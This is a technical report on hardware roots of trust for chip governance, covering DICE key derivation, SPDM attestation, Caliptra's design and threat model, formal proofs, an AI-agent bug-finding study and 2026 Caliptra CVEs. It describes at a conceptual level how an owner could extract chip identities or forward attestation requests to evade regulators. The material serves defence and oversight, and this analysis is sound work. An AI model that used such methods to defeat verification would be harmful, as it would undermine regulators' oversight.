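The *concise evidence* format gives devices that adopt it a common way to describe their measurements, which SPDM lacks. The Trusted Computing Group developed it with DMTF's SPDM committee. The device places a manifest at index 253, containing a table of contents followed by evidence in a compact binary encoding. The evidence uses the same structure as the manufacturer's reference values, so software can match the two. The manifest can also include an address where the verifier may find those values. It has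 measurement type 4 in SPDM 1.2 and type 10 from version 1.3.

Devices that follow this specification must be able to sign their measurements. They must also use SPDM's alias certificate model, or its DICE equivalent in version 1.1, because the device certificate model has no place for certificates that the layers issue.

To save space, the manifest can refer to a measurement at another index instead of repeating it. An intermediary, such as the server's own firmware, then converts the reference into a full entry for a remote verifier. It may sign the converted evidence with its own key, in which case the verifier relies on the intermediary rather than directly on the component. The intermediary can also include the original SPDM transcript, which an outsider who doubts the server's owner would have good reason to insist on.

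### Why a patch brings new keys

The same derivation allows a device to recover after an attack. Suppose an intruder uses a bug in the card's operating system to steal CDI₁. The manufacturer releases a patched version, *F*₁″, and at the next boot the card computes

CDI₁″ = HMAC(CDI₀, H(*F*₁″)).

The intruder knows the old CDI₁ and can look up the patch's hash, but cannot compute the new secret without knowing CDI₀, which they don't have. Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* described this automatic re-keying in 2018 as a benefit of the design. How much a patch helps depends on which secret the intruder took.

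| Stolen secret | What the thief can misreport | Patch that gives fresh keys |
|---|---|---|
| CDI₂ | Whatever layer 2 measures | Layer 0, 1 or 2 |
| CDI₁ | Layer 2 and whatever it measures | Layer 0 or 1 |
| CDI₀ | Layers 1 and 2 and whatever they measure | Layer 0, with a new certificate for the device |
| UDS | The same, under any version of layer 0 certified for that device | None |

The stolen keys still work after the patch because the thief has a valid certificate chain for the old firmware. Reinstalling that firmware also brings the old keys back, so the verifier must stop accepting the old version. Under the 2026 draft, a revocation list can name a measurement instead of a certificate's serial number, and a verifier then rejects any certificate that contains that measurement. One entry could cover every card with the vulnerable firmware.

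The Trusted Computing Group also says that a DICE device re-keys automatically when someone introduces malicious code, which is true of code that the device measures at its next boot. An intruder who takes over a running layer does not trigger a new measurement and can use any secrets that layer still holds.

A firmware patch changes the CDI, so a device that encrypted its files under the old one could no longer read them. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* therefore derives two CDIs, one for attestation and one for encrypting data.

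No patch helps if someone steals the UDS. The thief can combine it with the hash of any new layer 0 and repeat every later step to derive the same new keys as the device. If the device stores its keys encrypted, the thief also needs a copy of the stored keys. The remaining options are to reject the device's identity permanently or, if the hardware allows it, to give the chip a new UDS and certificate.

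The Trusted Computing Group notes that a chip's manufacturer or owner may know its Unique Device Secret (UDS), depending on how the secret got into the chip. An owner who knew a GPU's UDS could use an ordinary computer to impersonate that GPU without breaking into the chip. A regulator would therefore need to know how each manufacturer creates the secret and whether any copy exists outside the chip.

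## What Caliptra builds into a chip and which attackers it excludes

DICE leaves each manufacturer to build its own engine and protect its own secret. Caliptra is a ready-made design for both. Manufacturers build it into a larger chip (the *host chip*), such as a processor or a storage controller. It has its own small processor, boot code in read-only memory (ROM), cryptographic circuits, and a *key vault* holding secrets that software can use but not read. According to the 2.0 specification from the CHIPS Alliance (2025), Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and generates its chain of DICE keys within 200 milliseconds of starting.

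The CHIPS Alliance dates Caliptra 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025. Version 2.1 followed that autumn. Manufacturers are supposed to use the published design unmodified. Anyone can inspect the design, but an outsider cannot easily confirm that a particular chip matches it.

### The encrypted secret in the fuses

Caliptra's fuses hold a 512-bit encrypted seed, so somebody who copied only the fuses would have ciphertext rather than the UDS. At a *cold boot* (a start from the powered-off state), the hardware decrypts the seed to get the UDS, derives the chip's identity from it and immediately clears the UDS.

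The decryption key is built into the hardware. It is either a *class key*, which is the same in every chip of one design, or the output of a *physically unclonable function*, a circuit whose output varies from chip to chip because of tiny manufacturing differences. The CHIPS Alliance prefers the second option. An attacker can learn a class key by taking apart a single chip, and the loss of one chip "is not going to trigger any alarms". According to the specification, any key embedded in the design is therefore likely to become worthless within "a number of quarters". After that, only the difficulty of reading a chip's fuses protects its UDS.

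The specification describes three ways to create the seed in the newer of Caliptra's two operating modes. Caliptra's own random number generator can produce it, equipment outside the chip can supply it, or the manufacturer can combine the two. Outside equipment could keep a copy of the seed, and anyone with that copy and the decryption key could compute the UDS. A regulator worried about copies would therefore prefer a seed generated inside the chip and a decryption key unique to that chip.

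Opening Caliptra's debug port does not expose these secrets, because Caliptra clears the key vault and replaces the UDS with a publicly known debug value. The chip needs another cold boot before it can use its real identity again.

### From power-on to a signed report

A cold boot produces the chip's keys in this order:

1. The hardware decrypts the UDS, and the ROM derives the IDevID, the permanent identity key.
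2. The ROM derives the LDevID, the renewable identity key, from the UDS and *field entropy*, a random value that the owner can set in fuses.
3. The ROM checks the signatures on Caliptra's firmware and compares its security version number with a minimum stored in fuses. It then hashes the *first mutable code* (FMC), a small program that starts the rest, and derives an *alias key* for it.
4. The FMC hashes the main program, the *runtime firmware*, and derives an alias key for that. It withholds its own CDI and private key from the runtime firmware.
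5. The runtime firmware starts and offers a signing service to the host chip.

Each step adds a certificate to the chain that a verifier later checks.

| Certificate | Signer | What it tells the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The manufacturer's provisioning authority | Which chip this is |
| LDevID | ROM, with the IDevID key | The chip's current renewable identity |
| FMC alias | ROM, with the LDevID key | The hash of the FMC, the debug state, the security version numbers, and hashes of the manufacturer's and owner's firmware-signing keys |
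| Runtime alias | FMC, with the FMC alias key | The hash and security version number of the runtime firmware |
| Signing service | Runtime firmware, with the runtime alias key | The measurements of the host chip |

The ROM derives the IDevID before it measures any firmware, so a firmware update never changes the chip's permanent identity. The FMC's certificate records the debug state, which is also an input to the FMC's CDI, so the chip gets different alias keys when it boots with debugging enabled.

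The signing service follows the DICE Protection Environment. For example, a network controller's program for answering SPDM requests passes each message to Caliptra and receives a signature. The program never holds the private key, so malware that takes over the program cannot copy the key to another computer. The service also lets a key sign only while the measurements in its certificate match the current state recorded in Caliptra.

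### Passive mode and the eight early measurements

Caliptra can measure its own firmware, but in *passive mode*, the only mode in version 1, it relies on the host chip for measurements of the host chip's firmware. The host chip's ROM hashes the first piece of its firmware, sends the hash to Caliptra and then runs the firmware. Each piece does the same for the next. Caliptra stores the hashes and signs them on request, without examining the firmware.

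A malicious or faulty host chip could send Caliptra the hash of approved firmware and run something else, and Caliptra would sign the false measurement. The threat model table in the specification lists this attack and the alteration of measurements on their way to Caliptra, but leaves the mitigation blank for both. A verifier therefore has to trust the host chip's ROM as well as Caliptra.

Caliptra's ROM can hold at most eight measurements until the runtime firmware has loaded. During this period, the host chip must record every piece of security-sensitive code or configuration it loads. If it needs a ninth entry, the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next cold boot. Otherwise, the chip could sign a report that looked complete but omitted code or configuration that could change everything that ran after it.

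A manufacturer can avoid the limit by loading Caliptra's runtime firmware earlier. The rule also depends on the host chip reporting all its firmware, because Caliptra can count the measurements it receives but cannot detect firmware that goes unreported.

### Subsystem mode

Version 2 added *subsystem mode*, in which Caliptra controls whether firmware may run. A second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), runs code specific to the host chip. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), reports that the complete subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates, 62 per cent of them for cryptography and for storing and moving keys.

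At power-on, the server's BMC or a similar part sends three items in turn:

1. Caliptra's own firmware, whose signatures the ROM checks.
2. A signed manifest with the hashes of approved firmware for the host chip.
3. The MCU's firmware, which Caliptra writes into memory that the MCU cannot yet reach, hashes, and compares with the manifest.

If the hashes match, Caliptra lets the MCU run its firmware. The MCU then fetches firmware for the other processors in the host chip, and Caliptra checks each piece against the manifest before authorising it. In passive mode, by contrast, the host chip can run unapproved firmware, and only a verifier that later reads the measurements can flag it.

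The MCU's ROM varies by manufacturer and runs before any of these checks. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, this ROM still reports its own measurement to Caliptra. The manufacturer also has to build the circuits that hold back the other processors until Caliptra authorises their firmware, and the specification offers only recommendations for these circuits. A buyer who learns that a chip contains Caliptra still needs to ask which mode it uses and how the manufacturer connected it.

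### Two signatures on the firmware

Both the manufacturer and the owner sign Caliptra's firmware. Fuses hold a hash of the manufacturer's public keys, so the ROM rejects firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. The manufacturer can have up to four elliptic-curve signing keys and can revoke a compromised one by setting a fuse.

The firmware file carries the owner's public key, so an intruder could take genuine firmware, substitute a different owner key and add a matching signature. To prevent this, the host chip can have fuses that store a hash of the owner's key. Once the owner has set these fuses, Caliptra rejects any firmware without that owner's signature. If the fuses are blank, Caliptra accepts any owner key but reports the key's hash in the FMC alias certificate, where a verifier can detect a wrong key.

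Fuses cannot be reset, so an owner's key stored in them is a problem when the chip changes owners. In subsystem mode, the key can instead come from an authenticated record outside the fuses. If the owner has locked that record, it overrides the fuses. If a locked record is missing or damaged, the MCU's ROM tries to recover it and stops the boot if it cannot.

Dual signing limits both the owner and the manufacturer. A deceptive owner cannot run a version of Caliptra's firmware that signs false measurements unless the manufacturer has signed that version too. But once the owner's key is locked in, the manufacturer cannot update the firmware alone. If a regulator wanted every chip to run a new version, owners could decline to sign it, and the regulator could respond by rejecting attestations from the old version.

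### Replacing an identity that may already be stolen

If a thief copies the UDS of a batch of network cards before a cloud operator receives them, the operator cannot lock the thief out with a firmware update but can with field entropy.

When a card arrives, the operator instructs it to program field entropy. The host chip should mix a value from the operator with the output of an on-chip random number generator, and it burns the result into fuses. At the next reset the card has a new LDevID, which a thief who has only the UDS cannot derive. The operator registers this LDevID and from then on accepts only certificate chains that include it.

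The specification attaches several conditions:

- The thief must not be able to fully impersonate the card during registration. A valid IDevID signature on the new LDevID is not enough, because the thief can produce one too. The operator needs some other assurance that it is dealing with the real card, and the specification expects the programming to take place in a "clean room environment".
- The thief must not be able to read the field entropy afterwards. The method does not protect a card whose fuses somebody copies later, for example while it is away for repair.
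- The operator must reject every other LDevID for that card, even one with a valid IDevID signature, unless the card goes through registration again.
- The operator should keep its own list of accepted LDevIDs, because Caliptra has no general service for revoking them individually. The alternative is to revoke a certificate authority further up the chain.

Each chip has two 16-byte slots for field entropy, and each can be filled only once. If both are already filled, a second-hand buyer can still use the chip but cannot give it a new LDevID. Filling the slots is optional. If they are blank, the LDevID still depends on the UDS and is no weaker than the IDevID, but it does not protect against an attacker who already knows the UDS.

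Field entropy was designed to help an owner keep outsiders from impersonating its equipment. A regulator would get the same benefit only by registering the chips itself or by trusting the owner's registration. The regulator should also count chips by IDevID, since an owner can give one chip up to two new LDevIDs.

At the factory, someone between the chip and the provisioning authority could submit a false IDevID key for certification. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the chip's request, but the specification leaves the security of the manufacturing process to the manufacturer.

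### Which physical attacks are in scope

Caliptra's threat model covers two kinds of physical attack on an unopened chip. A *side-channel attack* infers a secret from the chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions, timing or sound. *Fault injection*, also known as glitching, disturbs the voltage, temperature or electromagnetic surroundings to make the chip err, for instance by skipping a signature check. The threat model's examples of fault injection include pouring liquid nitrogen over the package and heating it above 100 °C.

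For the most valuable secrets, the specification also assumes that the attacker controls all changeable code in the host chip, including Caliptra's own firmware. The UDS should stay secret even then, because the hardware clears it before any of that code runs.

Attacks that open the package are out of scope, but the specification's table of assets lists one, in which an expert could analyse the fuses and read the UDS seed. The suggested mitigation is to shield the fuses. Another passage requires fuse protection strong enough that reading the secret destroys the chip. Manufacturers must therefore make invasive attacks harder, but the specification contains no claim that Caliptra withstands them.

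The reasoning is that a thief who destroys a chip in a warehouse must account for the missing part. To use the stolen identity, the thief would typically have to slip a counterfeit into the supply chain, which the specification describes as the work of "a very powerful adversary". An attack that leaves the chip intact is more dangerous because the thief can return the chip and impersonate it later without detection. Preventing such attacks is the specification's highest priority among physical defences.

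How well a real chip meets these aims depends on its manufacturer. The threat model lists countermeasures against fault injection and power analysis as a "strong recommendation", and the project leaves the physical design and its certification to the manufacturer, so two chips with identical Caliptra code could differ greatly in how hard they are to attack.

### When the attacker owns the chip

A deceptive owner doesn't have to explain a missing part or meet a deadline. Against such an owner, shielded fuses act more as a deterrent than a barrier, because the owner must sacrifice one chip for each identity extracted by opening it.

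Suppose a company has declared 1,000 GPUs with Caliptra inside and wants to move 500 of them abroad secretly. Destructive extraction would not let it make those 500 appear to be in both places, because opening them to get their identities would destroy them.

The company could still extract identities from GPUs that had failed and go on reporting them as working, or sacrifice a declared GPU and use its identity for an undeclared one with unapproved firmware. It would need to find the decryption key only once if that were a class key, but if each chip had a unique key, it would have to recover both the key and the seed every time.

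An extraction method that left the GPU working would be far more useful to the company, which could use a copy of the identity to answer from the declared building while the GPU ran elsewhere. Caliptra's threat model includes such methods, but because Caliptra is a tiny part of a large, electrically noisy chip, the specification calls for side-channel protection "only against extremely resourceful attackers". A large AI company or a state could be such an attacker, with thousands of identical chips to practise on. Anyone relying on Caliptra for chip governance would therefore need laboratory tests of the finished chip, on the assumption that its owner is the attacker.

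### Which chips contain it

When the founders completed version 1.0, Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) reported that chips with Caliptra would start to reach the market in 2026. The 2.0 specification calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, meaning that the companies have committed to putting it in planned products. The specification doesn't name any chips or give a shipping date. In October 2025, Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption", also without naming a chip.

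Evidence about named products is strongest for chips that manage and secure servers. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit and says that Caliptra measures the firmware of the unit's other security block before that firmware runs. Customers can therefore order a chip with Caliptra, but the offer doesn't show how many have done so.

ServeTheHome photographed ASPEED's AST2700, a new BMC, on a circuit board and listed Caliptra among the chip's new features. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware in software, has boot code that handles Caliptra manifests for this chip. ASPEED had delivered samples by early 2024 and expected mass production in 2025 (ASPEED Technology, 2024), but that forecast does not confirm that the chip shipped in volume.

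Two other products are at an earlier stage. Semicon Leaders Asia's *ASPEED and Lattice Partner to Deliver Flexible Server Management* describes the AST1840, a management chip that supports Caliptra 2's boot method. According to StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026), ScaleFlux announced the FC6116, a solid-state drive controller with "Caliptra 2.0 compliance", and planned to send customers samples from the last quarter of 2026. Marvell and Nuvoton also belong to the CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra community, but membership does not show that either has put Caliptra in a product.

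None of these named products is a GPU or another AI accelerator. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but ABI Research reports that the company uses a proprietary root of trust in each family of its GPUs and data-processing units, which handle a server's networking and storage. Caliptra's published design is therefore little help in assessing an NVIDIA GPU that uses a proprietary root of trust. A regulator would have to examine that root of trust or rely on NVIDIA's account of it.

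## What formal proofs establish about SPDM and DICE

A formal proof shows that a design or program has a stated property in every case its model covers, including cases nobody thought to test. Researchers have proved properties of SPDM's messages and of one DICE implementation, and others have applied similar methods to some of Caliptra's circuits. The researchers studying SPDM also found a serious attack that used a combination of steps the first proofs had left out.

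### How a protocol proof works

In *symbolic analysis*, messages are expressions instead of strings of bits, and cryptography is perfect. The attacker can read, delete, alter and insert any message on the network, but can produce the signature Sign(*k*, *x*) only by knowing both *k* and *x*. Nobody can guess a nonce or find two inputs with the same hash.

The analyst writes the protocol as a set of rules. Each rule specifies what a party must have stored or received before it can take a step, and what it then sends. A *trace* is one possible sequence of steps. The analyst also specifies a property that every trace should have, and a program searches for a trace that lacks it.

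Take a check in which the device returns Sign(*k*, *m*), with no nonce. The property is that whenever the verifier accepts a measurement *m*, the device has signed *m* since the verifier asked. The program would find this trace:

1. The device signs the hash of its clean firmware, and the attacker records the answer.
2. Somebody replaces the firmware.
3. The verifier asks for a measurement, and the attacker sends the recording.

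A fresh nonce removes this trace. A person could check a protocol this small by hand, but SPDM allows restarts, optional steps and any number of parallel sessions, so it has infinitely many traces and the program has to reason about all of them together.

The Tamarin prover, a widely used program of this kind, either proves the property, returns an attack trace or runs without finishing. A mistake in the model can make a proof meaningless. For example, if the modelled device can never answer, Tamarin can prove that no attacker can make it answer wrongly. Analysts therefore also use Tamarin to look for a trace in which the protocol works as intended, a usual test according to *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026).

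### Four models of SPDM 1.2

*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) presented the first formal models of the protocol, based on version 1.2.1. Until then, the only public security analysis was a three-page threat model in a DMTF white paper. Researchers had thoroughly analysed TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic, but none of those proofs apply to SPDM. Although SPDM borrows much from TLS 1.3, its transcripts and sequences of steps differ too much.

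The work took six to seven person-months, much of it spent extracting the rules from almost 200 pages of prose. The whole protocol was too large for Tamarin, so the researchers split it into four models. One covers attestation, and the other three cover the ways to start a session: with certificates, with public keys installed in advance, and with a pre-shared secret key.

For attestation, the central result concerns measurements. In simplified form it is

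Accept(*pk*, *m*) at time *i*, and Honest(*D*, *pk*) ⟹ Sent(*D*, *m*) at some time *t* < *i*.

The Tamarin prover took six seconds to prove that if a requester accepts signed measurements *m* under the public key *pk*, and *pk* honestly belongs to device *D*, then *D* sent *m* earlier. An attacker who controls the whole network therefore cannot forge or alter the measurements.

| Property | Result |
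|---|---|
| A device that passes a challenge holds the expected private key | Proved |
| Signed measurements arrive as the device sent them | Proved |
| In mutual authentication, both sides agree on keys and transcript | Proved for all three kinds of session |
| An attacker cannot learn the secret that sets up a session | Proved for the requester, but for the responder only with mutual authentication |
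| Session keys from before a key update stay secret if a later key leaks | Proved only in a restricted model |

The last proof exhausted a machine with 756 GB of memory until the researchers limited each party to taking each step once per session.

DMTF advises completing a challenge before asking for measurements, but Cremers and colleagues found no need for this in their models, because the signature on the measurements was enough. An earlier challenge also does not protect measurements that the device later returns unsigned.

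The researchers also pointed out weaknesses that the proofs do not remove. In pre-shared key mode, the device may omit its nonce. Protection against replay then depends on session numbers, and each side contributes only two bytes to them, so an attacker can wait for a repeat. Manufacturers can also add their own messages to SPDM with few restrictions, and a message that reused the protocol's secrets could undo the guarantees. The researchers recommended forbidding such reuse and blocking remote certificate installation by default.

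The models simplify certification by having a single authority certify each device directly and giving each device only one certificate slot. They leave out manufacturers' own messages and do not analyze downgrade attacks in detail. When the researchers substituted deliberately broken cryptography, the authentication of measurements failed, as expected. Because the protocol was split across models, none of them could represent an attack that used two kinds of session at once.

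### The attack between two modes

In 2023 three researchers thought that a single model of all of SPDM's modes was beyond existing methods, but they went on to build one. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024) reports that Tamarin found an attack in the model and that the researchers then carried it out on libspdm, DMTF's reference code.

The flaw is in the last step of setting up a session. When a device requires mutual authentication, a requester that starts with a Diffie–Hellman exchange proves its identity by signing the transcript. In a pre-shared key session, it sends only a keyed hash, which is enough because only a holder of the shared key could have computed it. Each mode is secure on its own, but a vulnerable device would accept the keyed hash in place of the signature in a session that started with Diffie–Hellman. Anyone can take part in a Diffie–Hellman exchange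 and learn the resulting secret, so an attacker could compute the hash and pass as an authenticated requester with neither a certified private key nor the shared key.

The flaw affects versions of libspdm before 2.3.1, according to NIST's vulnerability entry, *CVE-2023-31127 Detail* (May 2023). It matters only on devices that support both modes and require mutual authentication. OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) rates its severity 9.0 out of 10, assuming a low-privileged attacker on a neighbouring network.

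A component is at risk if it uses mutual authentication to determine whose commands to accept. The requester is not affected, so a BMC that checks a GPU's firmware would still receive genuine measurements.

The 2024 paper reports that DMTF put the paper's fix into both libspdm and the standard, and that Tamarin proved the repaired protocol free of attacks between modes. According to the vulnerability entry, however, the SPDM specification never contained the flaw. If only libspdm was wrong, updating it fixes the problem. But if the text of version 1.2 also allowed the combination, a manufacturer that wrote its own code from that text could have the same flaw, and a buyer would need to test for it.

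The proofs cover version 1.2 but not the behaviour added in newer versions. The post-quantum signatures in version 1.4 would make little difference to a symbolic model, which treats every signature scheme as unbreakable. Replacing Diffie–Hellman with ML-KEM is a larger change, because one side now encrypts a secret to the other's temporary public key. Cremers and colleagues mention an earlier proposal for such an exchange in SPDM, but that proposal leaves the security analysis to future work. Version 1.3's support for several keys per algorithm would also need modelling.

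Other proofs do not assume perfect cryptography and instead concern an attacker's chance of forging an answer. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof of this kind for attestation in general. It starts from formal definitions of signatures and attestation and does not cover SPDM's message sequence.

### A DICE implementation with a proof

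Even a sound protocol gives little protection if the code on the device leaks its keys. *DICE\** (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) proves properties of working code for the DICE engine and layer 0, where bugs are hard or impossible to patch. The code is written in a language in which a function's type can state what the function must do. A checker rejects any function without a proof that it does so, and another tool translates the checked code into C.

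The code is memory-safe, so it avoids out-of-bounds reads and writes, a common cause of leaked secrets. Its outputs match a formal specification of the CDI, keys and certificates, so a secret cannot end up in an output by mistake. The order of instructions and the memory addresses the code uses do not depend on secrets, so an attacker cannot infer a key from them.

Encoding certificates took 16,564 of the 24,241 lines of code and proof for Layer 0. The proof establishes that two different certificates never produce the same bytes. Without that guarantee, malicious firmware might obtain a certificate that a verifier would read as containing the hash of approved firmware.

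A proof also depends on the right formal specification. The paper describes the derivation as HMAC(UDS, H(*F*₀)), but its formal specification and code both use HMAC(H(UDS), H(*F*₀)). The difference is harmless here, but the checker compares the code only with the specification, so a person has to notice if the specification is not the intended one.

The researchers compared their code with a hand-written version on a small 480 MHz microcontroller.

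| | Hand-written | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Engine, boot time | 786 ms | 689 ms |
| Layer 0, boot time | 313 ms | 208 ms |
| Engine, size | 72 KB | 68 KB |
| Layer 0, size | 92 KB | 92 KB |

The proof did not make the code faster. The two engines used different signature algorithms, and the verified layer 0 had its own small certificate library instead of a general-purpose one. Still, the figures are evidence against the objection that verified code is too slow or too large for cheap devices.

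The guarantee depends on 815 lines of C and 38 lines of assembly that nobody verified, as well as on the proof tools and the C compiler. The verified engine calls a function to block access to the UDS, but on this microcontroller the function is empty, so the unverified boot loader has to block access instead. The guarantee also depends on the manufacturer certifying only genuine devices. It doesn't cover attacks that use fault injection, electron microscopes or secrets leaked in the supply chain, which a deceptive owner or a supply-chain intermediary might well try.

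In 2024 slides, Mihalcea suggested that formal modelling could help find problems in the DICE Protection Environment before the standard was final. Such a model would also be useful for Caliptra's signing service.

### Proofs about Caliptra's circuits

Formal work on Caliptra covers individual hardware blocks. The project's documentation includes a formal-verification overview and a set of proofs for the elliptic-curve block, which makes and checks signatures. These proofs do not cover the boot sequence or the host chip that supplies Caliptra with measurements. Caliptra also uses many blocks from lowRISC, a non-profit chip developer. lowRISC's *Security IP* offers an encryption block with a formal set-up for checking leakage before manufacture.

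Leakage has been a particular concern in Adams Bridge, Caliptra's accelerator for post-quantum cryptography. The usual defence against attackers who measure a chip's power use is *masking*. The circuit splits each secret *s* into two random-looking shares such that

*s* = (*s*₀ + *s*₁) mod *q*.

With *q* = 3,329, the secret *s* = 5 could be split into 3,000 and 334 one time and 12 and 3,322 another. Neither share alone gives any information about *s*. The protection can fail if any wire in the circuit carries a value that depends on both shares.

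*The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) describes two outside analyses of the first release. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh published experimental results from power analysis of its ML-DSA circuit. Saarinen reviewed the design and found that it was only partially masked and that the signing key was not split into shares. The second release masks more of the calculation.

Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, searched all 30 masked modules of the accelerator, 1.17 million cells in total, for wires that depend on both shares. Analyzing one clock cycle at a time took 8.7 seconds. Following values across several cycles flagged 12 modules that the single-cycle analysis had not.

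A flagged wire may still be safe if fresh randomness hides the secret, but it takes a closer check to tell. In one module of 5,543 cells, Iskander and Kirah proved 198 of 363 flagged wires safe and left the other 165 for the designers to examine as possible but unconfirmed leaks. As of April 2026, they had applied the closer check to only two of the 12 newly flagged modules.

Their proofs assume that an attacker observes one wire at a time and that signals change cleanly. In a real chip, signals can flicker before they settle and neighbouring wires can affect each other, so the finished chip still needs laboratory measurements. Protocol models usually ignore leakage, but *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati, 2025) begins to add it. It extracts a model from a compiled program, WhatsApp in one case, and combines it with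 a description of what the hardware leaks.

### Keys, devices and careless verifiers

The Tamarin result for measurements covers the exchange only up to the point where the requester accepts a correctly signed report. It holds even if the verifier never compares the report with a reference value, or if it accepts firmware with a known flaw.

Cremers and colleagues observe that SPDM authenticates keys rather than devices, and does not check that a hardware identifier belongs with a particular key. They recommend adding those identifiers to the transcript. That would help when several devices share a pre-shared key, but not when an owner has extracted a key from a chip, because the computer that now holds the key can also send the identifier.

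The proof also does not rule out a substitution attack. If an owner forwards a regulator's request to a genuine GPU in another country, the property proved with Tamarin still holds, because the device with that key did send the report.

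## Bugs found in root-of-trust firmware and protocol code

Most of the code in a root of trust has no formal proof. Caliptra's core firmware has about 37,000 lines. A mistake in one of its checks can let altered firmware run or cause the chip to sign a false report. Evidence about such mistakes comes from security advisories, audits, laboratory measurements and, more recently, searches by AI agents.

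### An AI search of three open designs

*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to look for bugs in three open-source projects: Caliptra; OpenTitan, a security chip that ships in Chromebooks; and OpenPRoT, firmware for the separate chip that checks a server's other components.

Automatic bug-finders often look for crashes, but many flaws in a root of trust don't cause any. Some deliberate safeguards also look like mistakes. OpenTitan checks certain values twice so that one glitch cannot skip the check, and an agent that doesn't know this may report the second check as redundant. Mjolnir therefore gives its agents a threat model for each project, at most 90 lines long, which lists the secrets to protect and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. The search has six steps:

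1. One agent studies the project and summarises its structure and deliberate safeguards.
2. Other agents audit one source file each, looking up related code as needed.
3. An agent merges reports of the same flaw.
4. A sceptical reviewer agent rejects reports that the code and threat model do not support.
5. An agent writes a test that triggers the flaw in the project's own simulator or test system.
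6. An automatic check looks for changes to the code under examination, and the reviewer agent then judges whether the test demonstrates the flaw.

Mjolnir scanned 72,200 lines of code. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs: 46 in Caliptra, 10 in OpenPRoT and 8 in OpenTitan. The number of distinct bugs is lower because 37 of the Caliptra findings came from nine scans of the same runtime firmware, and the researchers did not remove duplicates between scans. Three of those scans produced 24 confirmed findings but about 16 distinct bugs.

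The count also includes missing safeguards that matter only if an attacker also has something else, such as physical access. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding details while the projects work on fixes, so outsiders cannot yet judge how many of the bugs are serious.

### Precision, recall and cost

*Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real, and *recall* is the share of real bugs that a search finds. Nobody can measure recall for unknown bugs, so the researchers scanned an older release of Caliptra's core firmware with 34 known bugs. Its maintainers fixed all 34 after the training data cutoffs of the two Gemini models.

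| Model | Findings per scan | Confirmed findings | Known bugs found | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 24 of 24 | 10 of 34 | $180 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.7 | 10 of 12 sampled | 17 of 34 | $31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | Not tested | $8 |

All the columns except known bugs are for the runtime firmware. Scans of the other five targets, all with Flash, cost $39 to $146 each. For comparison, the researchers ran a single Flash agent without Mjolnir's review steps, in four configurations. These scans cost about $4 each and had a precision of 67 to 79 per cent. The best configuration found 7 of the known bugs with Flash and 12 with Argon. Mjolnir's clearest advantage is therefore fewer false alarms. Its lead on known bugs comes from one scan per configuration and could partly be chance.

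With Flash, the auditing agents found 18 of the 34 known bugs, but the sceptical reviewer then dismissed 8 of those 18. Results also varied between scans. In five Flash scans of the runtime firmware, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound.

Three Caliptra maintainers, who judged findings without knowing which system had produced them, often disagreed about what counted as a bug. On the 56 findings that more than one of them reviewed, they agreed 51 per cent of the time. Their score on a standard measure of agreement was −0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw by itself, while another was more willing to count missing safeguards as bugs.

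The researchers, one of whom belongs to the Caliptra project, settled the 26 disputes by checking the code and judged 20 of the findings real. Six of Flash's 24 confirmed findings were confirmed this way. Without any disputed findings, Flash still has 18 out of 18, so its high precision does not depend on those judgments. But the total of 64 depends on a broad definition of a security bug, which one of the project's maintainers did not fully share.

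### Caliptra's advisories of 2026

Between June and August 2026, the Caliptra project disclosed five vulnerabilities, each with a number in the public CVE catalogue and a severity score out of 10.

CVE-2026-5818 has the highest score, 7.2. It affects updates that replace the firmware of the MCU, the second processor in subsystem mode, without restarting the chip. According to OSV's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026), Caliptra's code checked a function's return value incorrectly, so verification of the new firmware could be bypassed. An attacker who already had high privileges could then run unapproved firmware on the MCU, which loads firmware for the rest of the host chip. NVIDIA's offensive security team found the flaw, according to Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026), which lists versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as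 unaffected.

CVE-2026-7328 (6.8) is a missing permission check. The host chip controls Caliptra through commands, some of which include a memory address for Caliptra to use. OSV's *Unverified AXI Address in Subsystem Mode Commands Enables Denial of Service* (2026) lists three commands that version 2.1.0 accepted without proper authorisation or a check of the address. A local attacker could use them to stop Caliptra from working, which would leave the chip unable to attest. Any further harm depends on what the manufacturer has placed at the addresses Caliptra can reach. MacDonald and colleagues, who found the bug with an early prototype, say it could allow arbitrary direct access to memory.

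CVE-2026-11836 has a severity score of only 1.8. A manufacturer can unlock a chip for debugging by signing a token for that chip. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11836 Detail* (2026), Caliptra did not properly check which chip the token was for, so another chip that trusted the same signing key could accept it. An attacker needs access to the manufacturer's signing service and cannot reuse old tokens because each is tied to a fresh 384-bit nonce. The flaw mainly affects a manufacturer that wants to unlock one returned chip without giving anyone the means to unlock others.

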